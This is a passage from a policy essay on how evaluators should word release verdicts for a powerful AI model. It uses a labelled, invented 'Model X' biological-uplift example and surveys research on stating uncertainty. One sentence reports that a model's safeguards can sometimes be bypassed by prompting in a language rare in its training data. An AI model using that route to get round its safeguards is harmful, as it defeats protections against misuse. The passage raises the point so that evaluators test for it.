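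Finally, the evaluators could give verdicts under several standards. Model X would pass at a threshold of 5 per cent and fail at 1 per cent. This helps when people disagree mainly about how to weigh a missed danger against a needless delay, but whoever picks the standards can skew the result. A developer could choose thresholds of 5, 10 and 20 per cent and announce that its model had passed all three. Evaluators can prevent this by publishing the ratio between the two harms at which the verdict changes. If *q* is the probability of danger, that ratio is (1 − *q*)/*q*, which for Model X is 0.97/0.03, or about 32. Anyone who thinks a missed danger is more than 32 times as bad as a needless delay should oppose release, and anyone who thinks it is less bad than that should support it. The ratio does not address other objections, such as that nobody asked those at risk for their consent.

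Combining two of these policies seems best for the release of a powerful model. The evaluators should apply a threshold set by a public body and print the ratio beside the verdict, so that people who reject the threshold can still use the estimate.

### A full verdict on Model X

A minister could check almost nothing in the statement "Model X is safe to release". The table uses invented details to show what a full statement might contain.

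| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim and scope | With its filters on, Model X does not double a beginner's chance of completing the laboratory work needed to make a virus. The claim covers the next 12 months. It does not cover trained biologists, stolen copies or cyberattacks. |
| Probability | The chance that this claim is false is about 3 per cent. The evaluators' individual estimates run from 1 to 8 per cent. |
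| Quality of evidence | Limited. We ran one trial with 700 beginners on harmless tasks and spent six weeks trying to break the filters, in English only. |
| Evidential threshold | Release is acceptable if the evaluators' median estimate is below 5 per cent. |
| Errors weighed | Releasing a dangerous model counts as 19 times as bad as delaying a harmless one by six months. The verdict would change at a ratio of about 32. |
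| Who chose the weights | The national regulator, after a public consultation and before testing began. The developer could comment but had no vote. |
| Dissent | Two of the nine evaluators put the risk at 8 per cent and would delay release until someone has tested the filters in other languages. |
| What would change the verdict | A repeatable way past the filters, a theft of the model, or a new trial in which beginners with the model do at least twice as well. |
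| Verdict | Model X meets the regulator's standard for release. |

The statement no longer calls the model "safe", because the evaluators can establish only that it meets a standard. It also shows that the model passes because the regulator decided to use the median, which the short sentence did not mention. The individual estimates run from 1 to 8 per cent, and the threshold is 5 per cent. If the rule had required every estimate to be below the threshold, the same evidence would have kept the model off the market.

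The line about dissent is more useful than saying only that "some experts" have concerns. Bengio and colleagues report that people can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language that is rare in its training data. If two evaluators disagree about a model's safeguards because nobody has tested them in such languages, a minister who is told this can order the test.

A version for the minister could read as follows:

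> On limited evidence, we think there is about a 3 per cent chance that Model X would give beginners serious help towards a biological weapon. This is below the regulator's 5 per cent limit, but two of our nine evaluators would delay its release. We have not tested what trained biologists could do with it, and we would withdraw this advice if anyone found a reliable way past its filters.

### Does stating uncertainty reduce trust?

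Experts may worry that a minister or the public will trust them less if they admit so much doubt. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the online experiments, participants read short texts about subjects such as British unemployment, migration or the number of tigers in India. Some saw only a figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a statement that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

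The table combines the four online experiments. It gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with people who saw only the figure.

| Outcome | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

An effect of −0.15 is small. If trust follows a bell curve, about 56 per cent of people who saw no range trusted the figure more than the average person who saw one, compared with 50 per cent if the range had no effect. For the verbal statement, the share is about 71 per cent. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source. On the BBC website, readers who learned that unemployment was 3.9 per cent, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as other readers did.

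These results support writing "3 per cent, with estimates from 1 to 8" rather than "there is some uncertainty about the risk". However, in one experiment, doubling or halving the range made no significant difference to how uncertain the figure seemed to readers. They noticed that there was uncertainty but not how much, so a minister might react in the same way to a range of 2 to 4 per cent as to one of 1 to 8. The evaluators should therefore explain what the range means for her decision, for instance that its upper end is above the limit.

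People's views on migration affected how much they trusted the migration figures, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty. Other research has found more divided reactions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies in which 25 to 49 per cent of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent took it as a sign of the opposite. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people about Covid-19 statistics. A range slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source.

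These results should make experts less afraid of giving ranges, but they may not apply fully to AI. Van der Bles and colleagues studied British readers and facts about the past and present, such as the number of unemployed people. They did not test forecasts or frightening subjects, and they acknowledge that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to accept. Stating uncertainty never significantly increased trust, so experts who do it should have another reason, such as helping people decide.

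### Length and responsibility

A full statement is worth writing when officials will act on a verdict and a mistake would do serious harm. Most of the hundreds of judgments that Bengio and colleagues make do not need one, and nobody would read a table for each. The finding that a model did better than 94 per cent of virologists, for example, can stand alone because it is a measurement and not a verdict on what to do. Reusing parts of a full statement also reduces the work. A regulator can set the scope, the weights and the threshold once and apply them to every new model, so that evaluators fill in only the remaining lines.

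The minister will usually read only the two sentences, so whoever writes them has considerable influence. A writer who left out the dissent, or the words "on limited evidence", could make the same verdict sound much more secure. A fixed rule would help. The short version should always include the probability, the threshold and who set it, and the most important thing that nobody has tested.

Another objection is that qualifications let developers avoid responsibility. A company that says it "cannot rule out" harm is right whatever happens, and after a disaster it can point to the warning. This is a fair complaint about vague qualifications, but precise ones can make a developer easier to hold to account. Suppose a company gives each of 100 products a 3 per cent chance of causing some moderate harm, and ten of them do. If the estimates were right and the cases independent, the chance of ten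 or more would be only about one in a thousand. A company that had called all 100 "low risk" could still claim to have been right.

Catastrophes are too rare for such a check, and one disaster would not prove that the estimate of 3 per cent was wrong. For catastrophic risks, the line about what would change the verdict is more useful. If someone publishes a reliable way past the filters and the developer keeps selling the model unchanged, anyone can see, before any disaster, that the developer has ignored a condition of the approval. Bengio and colleagues point out that courts may find it hard to trace harm from AI to a particular decision, partly because developers do not publish full information about how they manage risks. A dated statement of who accepted which risk, and on what evidence, would make the harm easier to trace.

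Developers could still abuse the line about scope. A company whose model is most dangerous in the hands of trained biologists could commission a careful verdict about beginners and advertise the result. The regulator should therefore decide which dangers a verdict must cover. The law should also make clear that a developer does not escape liability by disclosing a risk.
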